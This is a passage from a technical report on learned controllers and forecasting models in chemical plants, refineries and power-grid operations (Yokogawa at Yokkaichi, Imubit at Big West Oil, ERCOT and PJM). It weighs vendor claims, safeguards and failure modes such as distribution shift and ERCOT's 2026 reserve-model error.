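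All the figures come from the plant's operator or the supplier. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, and Hasegawa's article describes his own company's product. The best independent sign that the controller works is that ENEOS Materials kept using it. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model. A plant manager would have little reason to keep a controller that long if it made bad butadiene or wasted steam. This suggests that the controller is useful, but it doesn't confirm the 40% figure, and four years on one column is too little to show much about rare accidents.

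### What limits the controller

A poor decision on this column could let the liquid rise too high or fall too low, which would at least spoil some product. Butadiene is also highly flammable, so a loss of control could be dangerous. Sakura said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

Rule-based limits restrict the controller's commands. The distributed control system's usual alarms stayed active, as did its interlocks, which are fixed rules that block an action unless certain conditions hold. The plant's separate safety instrumentation also stayed active, and engineers rate its reliability by methods that do not depend on the learned controller. The team planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned. The published accounts do not specify the limits or how often they blocked a command.

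The operators can switch the controller off and return to normal operation of the distributed control system. At Google's data centers and in the Trane trials, a similar switch handed control to an automatic fallback controller. At Yokkaichi, conventional control had never managed these valves, so the fallback is an operator adjusting them by hand every 15 minutes. That worked well in 2022, when the operators did it every day. After four years of automatic operation, some of them may be out of practice, and newer staff may never have done it. Yokogawa presents the lighter workload as a safety benefit because it reduces stress and input errors. This is reasonable for ordinary days, but the plant has to train operators to adjust the valves by hand if the off switch is to remain a good defence.

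Staff can also go back to an earlier version of the model. They told Yokogawa that they were building a new version and would return to the current one if it did not work. This protects the plant against a bad update, as long as someone notices the problem before it affects the product.

### A standard function in CENTUM

At Yokkaichi, Yokogawa had to build a custom connection between the learned controller and CENTUM, its distributed control system. In February 2023 the company began selling FKDPP as a service for edge controllers, small industrial computers installed near the equipment. In 2025 Gopalakrishnan described a similar arrangement, in which a small program outside the control system exchanges data with it through a standard industrial interface.

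In November 2026 Yokogawa built the function into CENTUM itself. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces that version R7.02, on sale from November 19, supports "AI control" and adds "AI estimation" as standard functions. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary, describes a control block that runs an FKDPP model in the same controller as the ordinary loops and is monitored by operators like a PID loop. AI estimation runs on a separate station and calculates quantities such as product concentration from temperatures, pressures and flows.

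If that description is right, the learned controller no longer depends on a link to another computer, operators do not need to watch an unfamiliar screen, and it is easier to treat the controller like any other control loop. But a policy with hundreds of stored examples is harder to check than three tuning constants, and needs the kind of review that ENEOS Materials carried out. According to Le Fil IA, the customer evaluates each model before using it, so the quality of the review will vary from plant to plant.

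Each process also still needs its own trained model, and therefore its own simulator. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes a Yokogawa service that uses deep learning to generate the simulator from two years of plant records, which could save much of the work of building one from design information. But such a simulator may be unreliable for operations that the records don't cover, and the learned controller at Yokkaichi moved the valves in ways that its operators had never considered.

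## Neural-network control in refineries and petrochemical complexes

The butadiene controller at Yokkaichi adjusts valves directly, but learned controllers in refineries usually choose setpoints for the existing controls. The evidence for these refinery controllers is weaker because most of the figures come from the companies that sell the software, often without a clear baseline.

The four examples in this section range from closed-loop control to an announced project. Big West Oil, which owns a refinery in North Salt Lake City, Utah, runs controllers from Imubit, a Houston software company. Jingbo Petrochemical in eastern China uses a model from SUPCON, a Chinese maker of control systems. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, developed its own software. Borouge, a plastics maker, has tested a Honeywell system in Abu Dhabi.

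| | Big West Oil | Jingbo | Evonik Oxeno | Borouge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Setpoints | Forecasts, warnings and automatic changes of crude oil or product grade | A recommended operating point | Recommendations and automated decisions in abnormal situations |
| How often | About once a minute | Quality forecasts within minutes; control interval not stated | Within seconds | Not stated |
| Where it goes | Existing advanced control or distributed control system | Not stated | Operators' dashboard | Control room; details not stated |
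| Who approves it | Nobody approves each move; operators can switch it off | Staff supervise | The operator | Not stated |
| What stays conventional | All the controls below the setpoints | Not stated, probably the basic loops | The whole control system | Not stated |
| Who reports the results | The refinery and Imubit | SUPCON and Jingbo | Evonik | No measured results |

### Three controllers at Big West Oil

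Big West's refinery is fairly small, with a capacity of 36,000 barrels of crude oil a day. Its catalytic cracker breaks heavy oil into gasoline and lighter products, and a tower called the debutanizer then separates the gasoline from the lightest ones. When operators push the tower too hard, it floods, meaning that rising vapor holds up the liquid that should run down, and the separation gets worse. Because the tower is too small, the refinery often had to limit the cracker's throughput.

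Operators used to change one setting on the tower, wait a few hours for the result and then change another, according to Buenemann, a marketing manager at Imubit. The learned controller adjusts the heat at the bottom and the temperature at the top together. Travis Legrande of Big West and Mitchell McCloud of Imubit report in PTQ (2025) that the tower ran noticeably better within a day or two and that its throughput rose by 2%.

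The comparison is with manual operation, and conventional advanced control might have done as well. Craig and colleagues quoted higher vendor figures for that kind of control, although those came from other plants.

A second controller sets the temperature in the cracker's riser, the pipe where the reaction takes place. Operators had changed this temperature about once a week. With continuous small adjustments, the yield of liquid products rose by 0.6% on average. The gain shrank when changes at the crude-oil tower altered the cracker's feed, an example of distribution shift. Buenemann reports that the team retrained the model on the new feed and expected the gain to return, but does not say whether it did.

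The third controller runs a tower that strips light material out of diesel. Diesel must have a flash point (the temperature at which its vapor can ignite) above a legal or commercial minimum. The refinery measured it in the laboratory only three or four times a day, so operators kept a margin above the minimum and lost some diesel to a less valuable product. The controller estimates the flash point continuously, which allowed a smaller margin. Buenemann says the margin fell from 5 degrees to 3. The PTQ article gives a larger reduction, about 4–5 °F from an original margin of 5–10 °F, perhaps because it covers a later period.

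The smaller margin requires a more accurate estimate. If the estimate were 4 degrees too high and the margin only 3, the refinery would make off-specification diesel until a laboratory sample revealed the error, up to six or eight hours later.

### From plant records to a setpoint

Imubit builds each controller in three stages, starting with models that estimate product qualities, such as the flash point, from temperatures, pressures and flows. Imubit's *Discover Your Plant’s True Process Relationship* recommends at least 200 laboratory results for each estimated quality, which takes seven to ten weeks to collect at Big West's sampling rate.

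Next, a neural network learns how the unit responds to changes, typically from two to five years of records. Given recent measurements and a series of setpoints, it predicts what the unit will do. Engineers can use the network as a simulator.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains a policy in that simulator, over hundreds of thousands of simulated runs according to the PTQ article. Big West's riser controller pursues an objective made up of the dollar value of each product. In simplified form, a reward of this kind is

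reward = Σ (price × amount of each product) − energy cost − penalties for crossing limits

Suppose raising the riser temperature by one degree turns another 40 barrels a day of heavy oil into gasoline and costs $300 a day in energy. If gasoline is worth $20 a barrel more than heavy oil, the extra degree adds $800 a day in product value, for a net gain of $500. If the price difference falls to $5, it adds only $200, for a net loss of $100. Big West updates the controller's prices periodically, so if market prices change between updates, the controller can steer production toward the wrong product.

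The trained policy runs on a computer at the refinery. Imubit's *Closed-Loop Physical AI for refining and gas processing* describes how the policy sends setpoints minute by minute to the existing model predictive controller or, at plants without one, directly to the distributed control system. Engineers set an upper and a lower bound for every setpoint. If the permitted riser temperature is 980–1,000 °F and the policy outputs 1,004 °F, the on-site software will not send that value. The conventional controllers that receive the setpoints still apply their own limits, and PID loops still move the valves.

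As with BCOOLER, limits on the setpoints cannot guarantee how the plant responds. For example, the debutanizer's light product may contain at most 5% C5s (hydrocarbons with five carbon atoms). The policy learned to stay below 5% in simulation, so its success depends on the simulator's accuracy.

Engineers keep a second copy of the policy in the cloud, where they can test it under new limits or conditions. The copy that runs the refinery is isolated from the cloud, so it should not need a cloud connection, unlike Google's data-center controller.

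### How it differs from model predictive control

Conventional model predictive control in refineries usually relies on a linear model, in which the same change always has the same effect. Engineers build the model with step tests, moving one setpoint at a time and recording the response.

A single linear model cannot describe how a debutanizer responds to heat both before and after the tower starts to flood. Suppose each extra 1% of heat, with matching cooling at the top, lowers the C5 content of the light product by 0.2 percentage points until flooding starts at 104% of normal heat. Beyond that, each extra 1% raises the C5 content by 0.5 points.

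| Heat input (normal = 100%) | C5s forecast by the linear model | Actual C5s |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 104% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 107% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

At 107%, the linear model predicts an even cleaner product, but the actual product breaks the 5% limit. A neural network can learn this reversal if the records include enough flooding. Engineers who use a linear model can instead add a separate limit that stops the controller before the flood point, for instance on the pressure difference across the tower. This works, but a cautious limit leaves some of the tower's capacity unused.

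Neural networks can also serve as the model in model predictive control. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) cites a 2000 article on nonlinear model predictive control with neural networks. A patent, *Control system with optimization of neural network predictor*, claims a design that searches a neural model for the best moves, repeats the search for several possible futures and merges the results. Searching a neural model is harder than searching a linear one because the predicted profit can have several peaks, and the software may stop at a lower one.

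Imubit's trained policy differs from model predictive control in when the calculation happens. Model predictive control solves an optimization problem online at every step, as *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. A policy does most of the computation during training, and then a quick pass through a network turns measurements into setpoints. This saves computing time on a complicated model, but it makes it harder to adapt to changes. If engineers enter a lower flow limit after a pump fails, or enter new prices, a model predictive controller uses them in its next calculation. A policy will respond well only if its training covered similar limits or prices.

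Bloor and colleagues add that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee stability or remove a lasting gap between a measurement and its setpoint. They recommend combining it with established methods and describe their own design, in which a learned policy sets schedules and a lower-level model predictive controller enforces the limits. Imubit uses a similar arrangement in refineries that already have model predictive control.

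They also suggest a test for whether reinforcement learning is worth using. If a unit settles long before prices or feed change, engineers can recalculate the best steady setpoints after each change. Reinforcement learning becomes more useful when the plant and the economics change at similar speeds, because each decision then affects which options are available later. For example, a model in PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) used five days of context to separate brief yield gains from the slow decline of a process. A controller that optimized only for the next hour might keep favoring the brief gains.

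### Records with too few changes

Learning from old records avoids the disruption of step tests, but it works only if the records contain enough changes to learn from. Big West's records did not at first, because its database had compressed the measurements and hidden relationships between them. The refinery had to change how it stored data before the project could go ahead. The PTQ article also warns about setpoints that hardly ever move, a problem BCOOLER's developers found in their early records.

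The riser temperature was a difficult case. One change a week gives about 260 changes in five years, and operators presumably made many of them because the feed or the product prices had changed. A network could then mistake the effect of the feed for that of the temperature. Imubit states that it uses first principles to guide its models, which may help, but a short series of deliberate temperature changes would give more convincing evidence of the temperature's effect.

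Imubit argues that conventional models drift as feed and equipment change, and that a controller may keep using outdated assumptions without raising an alarm. Its own riser controller lost part of its gain for the same reason. Buenemann acknowledges this in *Closed-loop control on a refinery debutanizer, FCC riser and diesel stripper*: "A model learns the feed it has seen." After a major shutdown or a change of equipment, Imubit recommends retraining on two to three months of new data. Until it has those data, the refinery must either run the old model, with less reason to trust it, or return to conventional control.

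Operators at Big West can make that choice themselves. Their use of the controllers exceeded the project's 85% target, according to Buenemann, who credits early training. The refinery also lets operators practise handling simulated cooling failures and feed changes on the offline copy. This could help them keep the skills they need when the controller is off, although a simulator trained on records is least reliable for upsets that are rare in those records.

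Imubit reports more than 100 closed-loop controllers across its customers and an improvement in refining margin of $0.25 a barrel. That would be about $3.3 million a year at a refinery the size of Big West's. When it had just over 90 controllers, the company reported an improvement of $0.30 to $0.50 a barrel, according to PCNE's *Imubit Launches Closed Loop AI Optimization Solution for Process Industry*. Neither figure comes with an explanation of how it was calculated, so the drop could reflect less favorable sites, lower prices or a different calculation.

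### Advice at Evonik Oxeno

Evonik Oxeno trained its models on simulated data rather than operating records. Its engineers built a physical simulation of the process, checked it against real data, and used it to run more than a million operating scenarios. They then trained fast models to reproduce the results. Evonik said in a November 2026 article that a calculation that used to take hours now takes seconds.

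The COMPAS software is in use in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. One application is the production of 1-butene, which the plant has to separate from very similar molecules. Operators of such plants often use extra energy as a margin to protect product quality. The COMPAS dashboard recommends an operating point with a smaller margin, and the operator decides whether to use it.

Evonik reports about 6% less steam per unit of product and over 8.8% less CO<sub>2</sub> in the first applications. It gives no baseline period and doesn't explain why emissions fell more than steam use. It also cites 9–18% as a long-term potential. The 6% is modest enough to be believable, and Evonik has no outside software customers to impress, though it has an interest in looking efficient. Errors in the physical simulation would carry over into the fast models, but a person can still reject a bad recommendation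 before it is applied to the column.

### Measured and estimated results at Jingbo

Jingbo's refinery, which makes asphalt and fuels, appears to use closed-loop control for some tasks. Changing the crude oil takes eight hours and used to require more than 100 manual actions. SUPCON's model, TPT, now automates these changes and the switches between asphalt grades, according to a promotional feature in Sina Finance's *人民日报报道* (2026). Other parts of the system forecast product quality, monitor instruments and pumps, and warn of faults 5 to 30 minutes ahead.

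Zhao Peihui, a control engineer at the asphalt plant, said that staff used to spend six or seven hours during a change watching the data and making adjustments, and that they now supervise. His account is useful evidence about the workload, but it doesn't establish whether staff confirm any of the steps, or whether TPT writes setpoints or moves valves.

The feature's summary lists an 80% cut in control-room actions, 90% fewer alarms and a benefit of more than 5 million yuan a year (roughly $700,000) for one unit. It calls these results verifiable, but the main text describes the alarm figure as an estimate and the 5 million yuan as expected. Engineers may also have reduced the number of alarms by grouping or resetting them. The temperature at the furnace outlets is a more direct sign of better control, since it used to vary by 2 °C either way and now stays within 1 °C.

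Sina Finance reports that TPT is used in 29 industries. In October 2026, SUPCON's chairman, Cui Shan, more cautiously described the company's industrial AI business as still in commercial roll-out, according to Yicai's *中控技术：将继续推进TPT大模型在各行业的场景落地* (2026).

### Borouge and other announcements

Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) covers a live proof of concept at Borouge's complex in Ruwais. Software agents detect abnormal situations early, then recommend a response or act on the operator's behalf. A refinery optimizer works mostly in normal operation, where a mistake tends to cost money. These agents step in when something is already going wrong, which leaves less time to correct their mistakes.

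Honeywell's head of process automation said the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production". Borouge was more cautious, saying it would continue to demonstrate the technology and assess whether to extend it. The announcement mentions potential gains in efficiency and reliability but no measured ones. Borouge's chief operating officer called the project the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations, which is true only if the definition excludes the column at Yokkaichi.

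There is even less evidence so far for projects involving other well-known companies. Imubit (2025) announced a closed-loop project on the catalytic cracker at Preem's Lysekil refinery in Sweden. The project is expected to save fuel and reduce emissions. Honeywell is deploying AI at the Dangote refinery in Nigeria, but the $60 million gain in African Review's *Dangote refinery targets US$60mn AI gain* is a target.

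Panelists at an industry conference in June 2026 thought the Middle East was furthest ahead with industrial AI. They described North American companies as more cautious, partly because earlier digital projects had disappointed them (Hydrocarbon Processing, *ChemE Day 1*, 2026). The panel did not expect AI to replace conventional process control.

### Language-model assistants

Suppliers have also begun to offer control-room assistants that answer questions in ordinary language. Jingbo has several alongside its numerical model, including a general question-answering tool and "digital humans" for process, safety and equipment questions. They can take up to five minutes to answer or produce a report, which is fine for a shift summary but too slow for a controller that acts every minute.

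Time-series models such as TPT and language-model assistants are easy to confuse because they can share a design. TPT stands for Time-series Pre-trained Transformer, and most chatbots also use transformer networks. TPT works on sequences of measurements, so engineers can compare its forecast of a furnace temperature with the thermometer a few minutes later. A language model produces text. If an operator asks it why a pump tripped, it may find the right page of the manual or invent a plausible cause, and no sensor will automatically show whether the answer is wrong.

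An assistant that only answers questions works in advisory mode. One that can also change a setpoint or silence an alarm has more authority and needs safeguards beyond the bounds that engineers put on a numerical controller. A false explanation can mislead an operator without breaking any numerical limit, and official guidance advises against relying on language models for safety decisions. Safe behavior in one setting is also not enough evidence that an assistant will be safe in another. Imubit, which has an interest in selling controllers built for one unit, cites a proof by its co-founder Nadav Cohen's group at Tel Aviv University that an agent's ability to do a task safely does not transfer to a new setting the way its ability to do the task does.

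## Machine learning in power-grid dispatch and control

Grid operators use machine learning mainly for forecasting, and conventional optimization software then uses the forecasts to decide which power plants run. Researchers have also trained controllers to adjust voltages, disconnect customers in an emergency and switch power lines, but most published results come from simulations. For now, the forecasts matter more for safety, because they help determine how much spare capacity a grid has when a plant fails or demand rises unexpectedly.

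Two American grid operators have described in some detail how they use machine learning. ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand. PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia.

### How a grid operator balances supply and demand

A grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match demand from second to second. When generation falls short, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal value, 60 Hz in North America. If it drops far enough, protective relays disconnect customers to stop the fall.

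Some power plants take hours to start, so the operator has to plan ahead. The first step, unit commitment, usually happens the day before and settles which plants will be running in each hour. In simplified form, the software minimizes

Σ (running cost × output + start-up cost × starts)

over all plants and hours, while keeping enough capacity available for the forecast demand plus reserves. In Texas, plant owners make most of these decisions themselves in response to prices, but ERCOT can order more plants to start if the owners' schedules leave too little capacity.

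The next step is economic dispatch, which sets the output of the running plants every five minutes. Suppose plant A can produce 500 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, plant B 400 MW at $35 and plant C 300 MW at $80. For a demand of 700 MW, the cheapest dispatch is 500 MW from A and 200 MW from B. If demand rises to 950 MW, A and B run at full output and C supplies the last 50 MW. But if C needs two hours to start and operators did not start it in time, the grid is 50 MW short, and better dispatch software cannot prevent the shortfall.

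Demand also changes within each five-minute interval, so a feedback controller called automatic generation control sends small corrections to selected plants and batteries. To cover larger unexpected changes, the operator pays for reserves, which are capacity that can produce more power at short notice. *Recommendation regarding 2026 ERCOT Methodologies for Determining Minimum Ancillary Service Requirement* (Mago, 2025) describes four kinds of reserves in Texas.

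| Reserve | Response | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Every 4 seconds | Balances the grid between dispatch runs |
| Responsive reserve | Almost at once | Stops the frequency falling after a large generator trips |
| Contingency reserve | Within 10 minutes | Restores the frequency and covers forecast errors within the hour |
| Non-spinning reserve | Within 30 minutes | Covers longer forecast errors and lost generation |

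Operators also follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the sudden loss of any one generator, line or transformer. Suppose two identical lines, each with a limit of 1,000 MW, together carry 1,200 MW to a city. Each is within its limit at 600 MW, but if one failed, the other would have to carry all 1,200 MW. The dispatch software therefore holds the total to 1,000 MW and gets the other 200 MW from plants nearer the city, even if they cost more.

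Grid operators use forecasts for unit commitment, dispatch and sizing reserves. The most important quantity to forecast is net load (demand minus wind and solar output), because other plants and batteries have to supply it. If demand is 70,000 MW and wind and solar provide 35,000 MW, a 5% error in the demand forecast is 3,500 MW, or 10% of net load.

### Six demand forecasts in Texas

ERCOT forecasts hourly demand for the next seven days. Every five minutes, it also forecasts demand for the next two hours in five-minute steps. Woodfin and Billo (2024) explained the seven-day forecast to ERCOT's directors in *Board Education*. ERCOT's own models combine neural networks with linear regression, a simpler method that fits a weighted sum of the inputs. The inputs include the day of the week, holidays, and temperature, wind and cloud cover data from 49 weather stations.

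Four of the demand forecasts, called E, E1, E2 and E3, come from the same model and differ only in the weather forecasts they use. E and E1 each use one weather forecast for the whole state. E2 uses the most extreme available weather forecast for each part of Texas for the next day, and E3 does the same for four or more days ahead. Two more come from ERCOT's energy management system, the main control-room software. In June 2024, a seventh forecast, called M, was the average of these six, and ERCOT was about to add another from a vendor.

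Averaging helps when the forecasts make different mistakes, since a high one can offset a low one. It helps less here than it would with six separate models, because four of the six forecasts share one. If that model had not been trained on a certain kind of ice storm and its four forecasts were each 1,500 MW too low, M would be 1,000 MW too low even if the other two were exactly right. The different weather inputs protect mainly against a wrong weather forecast.

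ERCOT staff can choose among the forecasts. ERCOT publishes the results of all its models and marks the one it was using at the time, so outsiders can check the choice afterwards. It also runs a backcast, described on its *Load Forecast* page, in which the current model receives the weather that actually occurred. If the forecast was 70,000 MW, the backcast gives 72,000 MW and actual demand was 73,000 MW, then the weather forecast caused 2,000 MW of the error, which retraining the demand model would not fix. The demand model caused the other 1,000 MW.

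Some forecast errors are intentional. Many large customers cut their use when prices are high or supplies are tight, and Woodfin and Billo write that the published forecasts generally leave these cuts out. If ERCOT forecasts 85,000 MW without any cuts and customers then cut 3,000 MW, demand is 82,000 MW and the forecast looks too high. But a forecast of 82,000 MW might have persuaded some customers that no cut was needed. Leaving the cuts out is sensible when the forecast serves as a warning, but it makes the raw error a poor measure of the model's quality on the days when supply is tightest. Past demand would also need to be corrected for the cuts before being used to train a model, or the model would learn to include them in its forecasts.

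### Batteries and cryptocurrency miners

ERCOT uses a wider set of machine-learning methods for two newer quantities, the energy stored in the state's batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, mostly cryptocurrency miners. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) puts the miners' demand at 3,700 MW, more than twice that of the data centers ERCOT listed separately.

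ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes forecasting software that trains seven kinds of model at the start of each day on the past 240 hours of data. Most of the models are built from decision trees, which predict by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs. The software averages the models' forecasts and updates the result every hour. A neural network designed for sequences provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather.

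In a typical week, the forecast of large flexible demand was off by an average of 6.6%, or 185 MW. Between about 4 and 7 p.m., the error was 16%, or 449 MW. Solar output falls in the evening, prices can spike, and miners may switch off suddenly. The model is therefore least accurate when the grid often has little spare capacity, although 449 MW is small compared with ERCOT's reserves. The battery forecast had a lower error in the evening (4.3%) than over the whole week (6.2%).

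Training on ten days of data lets the models follow recent changes, but it leaves out other seasons. Butler reports that from June to September, miners often cut their demand earlier in the afternoon, because Texas bases part of large customers' transmission charges on their use during the highest-demand interval of each of those months. A model trained on the morning of June 1 has data only from late May, before this distribution shift, which recurs every year on a known date.

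Butler describes a second, statistical model that estimates how tight supplies will be and compares this with how miners responded in similar conditions since January 2023. It treats summer days separately if they are likely to be among the 11 with the highest demand. Miners have to guess when the monthly peak will come, so the model needs to predict their guess, which may differ from the true peak. Butler lists examining the days with large errors as a next step.

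### How accurate the forecasts are

In its May 2026 overview, ERCOT (2026) charts the average error of its day-ahead net-load forecast against a goal of 4,000 MW, equal to the output of several large power plants. Much of the error disappears before the forecast hour, as newer weather forecasts come in.

ERCOT's forecast for solar power alone was off by an average of 1,222 MW (3.6% of capacity) in May 2026 and 1,403 MW (4.1%) in June, according to Enverus. Enverus sells a competing forecast and reports average errors of 1,214 MW and 1,145 MW for its own. Its error was less than 1% smaller than ERCOT's in May and about 18% smaller in June, which included a long heat wave.

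Average errors can hide the days that cause trouble, so ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) rates the possible error two days ahead. For the peak hours of September 10, 2026, it rated the possible error as low for demand (below 1,500 MW), medium for wind and solar (1,500–3,000 MW each), and high for net load (more than 4,000 MW). Moderate errors in several forecasts can add up to a serious one if they happen together, as when a weather front arrives early and brings both clouds and falling wind.

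### How a forecast can cause a shortage

Suppose a grid's forecast errors average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 800 MW, and the operator holds 2,400 MW of reserves. Demand exceeds the forecast by more than the reserves only if the error is more than three standard deviations:

P(error > 2,400) = P(Z > 2,400 / 800) = P(Z > 3) ≈ 0.13%

Here Z is a standard normal variable. Over a year, this would come to about 12 hours in which the reserves were too small.

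Now suppose an unfamiliar kind of weather arrives, and the model's forecasts are 1,500 MW too low on average. The usual random errors come on top of that bias:

P(error > 2,400) = P(Z > (2,400 − 1,500) / 800) = P(Z > 1.125) ≈ 13%

The chance of a shortfall in any given hour has risen about a hundredfold, from 0.13% to roughly one in eight. The operator would need 3,900 MW of reserves to bring the risk back down, but has no reason to buy them because the forecast looks normal. Real forecast errors also include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, and power plants may fail in the same weather, so the true risk could be higher.

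In this example, the learned model does not control any equipment. It produces a number that leads the commitment software to start too few plants, and the dispatch software can use only those plants. By the time the shortage is visible, it is too late to start the slow plants. A software limit on each plant's output would not help, because every command is normal. Operators can still call on fast-starting plants, buy power from neighbors and ask customers to use less. If that is not enough, they have to cut customers off in rotation.

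PJM had a large miss of this kind during Winter Storm Elliott, when demand on December 23, 2022, came in several thousand megawatts above the day-ahead forecast. In its review, PJM pointed to the combination of a holiday weekend and a very fast drop in temperature, which had almost no precedent in its data. Plant failures were a larger problem than the forecast error. By the next morning, power plants with a combined capacity of more than 40,000 MW had failed or could not get fuel. PJM avoided cutting customers off, partly because it had scheduled far more capacity than the forecast required. The storm shows why reserves should cover forecast errors and plant failures together, since severe cold can cause both.

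### The 3,700 MW error in ERCOT's reserves

In 2026, ERCOT found a mistake in the model it uses to estimate how wrong its forecasts might be. ERCOT does not describe this model as machine learning, but a machine-learning model used for the same purpose could fail in the same way.

Mago describes how it works. For each month and hour of the day, a Monte Carlo simulation draws many combinations of forecast errors and power-plant failures over the next six hours. It then subtracts part of the spare capacity that has usually been available without ERCOT paying for it, 60% at night and 25% by day. The simulation looks for the amount of contingency and non-spinning reserve at which

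contingency + non-spinning reserve < net risk + max(regulation + responsive reserve, 3,000 MW)

happens with a probability of only one in ten years. Below 3,000 MW of operating reserves, ERCOT declares a Watch, a warning stage that comes before an emergency. The Texas regulator approved the method in November 2025, according to ERCOT's *2026 Minimum Monthly Ancillary Service Requirements* (2025), and ERCOT began using it on January 1.

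On July 27, ERCOT's *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026) reported to market participants that the model had processed and aligned its forecast-error data incorrectly. The optimization also had faults. As a result, the model assumed too little uncertainty, and the required reserves should have been about 3,700 MW higher in an average hour. If the posted amounts were close to the 5,100 MW that the market monitor had estimated for ERCOT's proposal, the correction would raise them by more than 70%.

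The error had lasted almost seven months. In May, ERCOT (2026) was still planning to refine the same model for use in 2027. The posted reserves were similar to the previous year's, so they would not have looked suspicious. A test with a known answer, like the unit tests BCOOLER's developers used, might have exposed the fault. For example, engineers could double all the forecast errors in the input and check that the required reserves rise by a reasonable amount.

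ERCOT reported no reliability problems from the lower reserves and gave two main reasons. Since a recent market change, the dispatch software chooses energy and reserves together every five minutes, and the software had bought more non-spinning reserve than the plan required because the price was low. The grid also had more spare capacity than ERCOT had expected, partly because companies had built more batteries.

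ERCOT's independent market monitor, the consulting firm Potomac Economics, goes further, concluding that the model greatly overstates the risk and makes Texans pay for reserves they don't need (McDonald and Reimers, 2026, *IMM Commentary on the 2027 AS Methodology*). The year included a severe winter storm and a summer peak about 6,000 MW above the old record, yet ERCOT declared no Watch and operating reserves never fell below 4,000 MW. The monitor argues that if the model were right about the risk, a shortfall this large should have produced a meaningful number of Watch hours.

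The record supports them on spare capacity, which was available when the grid needed it even though the model had included only part of it. The record is weaker evidence about rare disasters. The grid was never really 3,700 MW short of the corrected target, because the dispatch software was buying extra reserve in most hours. Also, seven or eight months without a Watch, even eventful ones, can't show how the grid would perform in a once-in-ten-years storm that disables many plants at once.

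Much of the dispute is about choices that data can't settle. The monitor wants reserves large enough to avoid cutting off customers, while ERCOT wants to avoid even a Watch. The monitor would also look one hour ahead, or three as a compromise, because high prices soon bring in more plants. ERCOT looks six hours ahead because some plants take longer to respond, and Mago writes that a shorter period would force it to order more plants to start. The two sides also count batteries differently. A battery that stores 200 MWh and can discharge at 100 MW counts as 100 MW if it has to last one hour, but as 50 MW if it has to last four.

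ERCOT decided not to correct the reserves for August, relying instead on its staff to watch conditions closer to the time and buy more reserves or order plants to start if the risk rose. Holt and Ögelman of the Lower Colorado River Authority, a public power supplier, were concerned that this would lead to more orders to start plants (*Comments on ERCOT's 2027 Ancillary Service Methodology*, 2026). From September 1, ERCOT raised the minimum non-spinning reserve in a limited number of hours, mostly overnight (ERCOT, 2026).

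ERCOT's longer-term plan is to adjust reserves closer to the day they are needed, and it lists machine learning as a possible way to forecast the amount. This could save money on calm days and add protection before a storm. It would also give a learned model a direct role in setting the safety margin, and people would have about a day to review the result, whereas the annual method goes through months of public debate. That debate did not catch the 2026 error, however, and with a daily forecast engineers could at least compare the model's estimates with the outcome each day.

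### Projects that PJM stopped

*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a volunteer team that used machine learning to forecast net interchange, the power that flows between PJM and its neighbors. A method based on decision trees performed very well for some of the connections, and PJM planned to put it into service, but it ended the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain the model.

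Forecasting models need maintenance, and staff with time to act on alarms, because people's habits change. From March to May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by an average of 10.4%. A model trained on earlier years would have forecast too much demand until someone corrected it. Walter and colleagues write that slower changes are harder to handle, because it is difficult to say when staff should retrain a model or go back to the old method.

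In another project, PJM tried to use the text of outage requests to identify those that involved switching on new equipment. Only a small share did, and the companies submitting requests wrote them differently, so each company's text needed separate preparation. The models worked in tests, but PJM judged the process too complex and kept the decision with its staff. It also stopped a project that detected unusual demand at individual points on the grid. The software could show a storm moving across an area, but this information didn't let operators do anything they weren't already doing.

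### Voltage control in Jiangsu

Learned controllers that act on the grid itself have made less progress. ERCOT's 2025 review lists controlling voltage, managing line congestion and recovering from blackouts as possible uses of reinforcement learning, but the tools ERCOT had already deployed were for forecasting. It was also developing software to detect price errors.

The best-known attempt to use reinforcement learning in a control center is Grid Mind, from a research institute of State Grid, China's largest grid company. Grid Mind adjusts voltages. Operators typically keep these within about 5% of normal, because high voltage can damage equipment and low voltage can lead to a collapse. The main tools are generator voltage setpoints and devices such as capacitors. Each one affects the voltage at many places, and the best combination changes with demand and with the lines in service.

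Grid Mind's developers first tested it on a standard simulated grid with 14 connection points. They then installed a prototype in the control center of State Grid's company in Jiangsu, a province with more than 80 million people. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-Time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller that receives new data on the grid's state every five minutes and suggests settings in less than a second. The controller is rewarded for keeping voltages normal and line losses low. It was trained mostly offline and updated periodically with new data.

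The published tests used snapshots of the real grid to calculate how it would respond to the suggested settings. Some accounts call this a live deployment. The data did come from the live grid, but the tests do not show that the settings reached generators without a person's approval, so the evidence is closest to shadow mode. It is stronger than shadow-mode evidence from a heating network would be, because engineers can calculate steady voltages accurately if they know the state of the grid. However, the calculation would miss a faulty measurement or a generator that did not follow its setpoint.

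### Emergency load shedding

Load shedding, or deliberately disconnecting customers, is a last resort that can keep a local problem from blacking out a whole region. The time available for the decision varies widely, and the case for using a learned controller varies with it.

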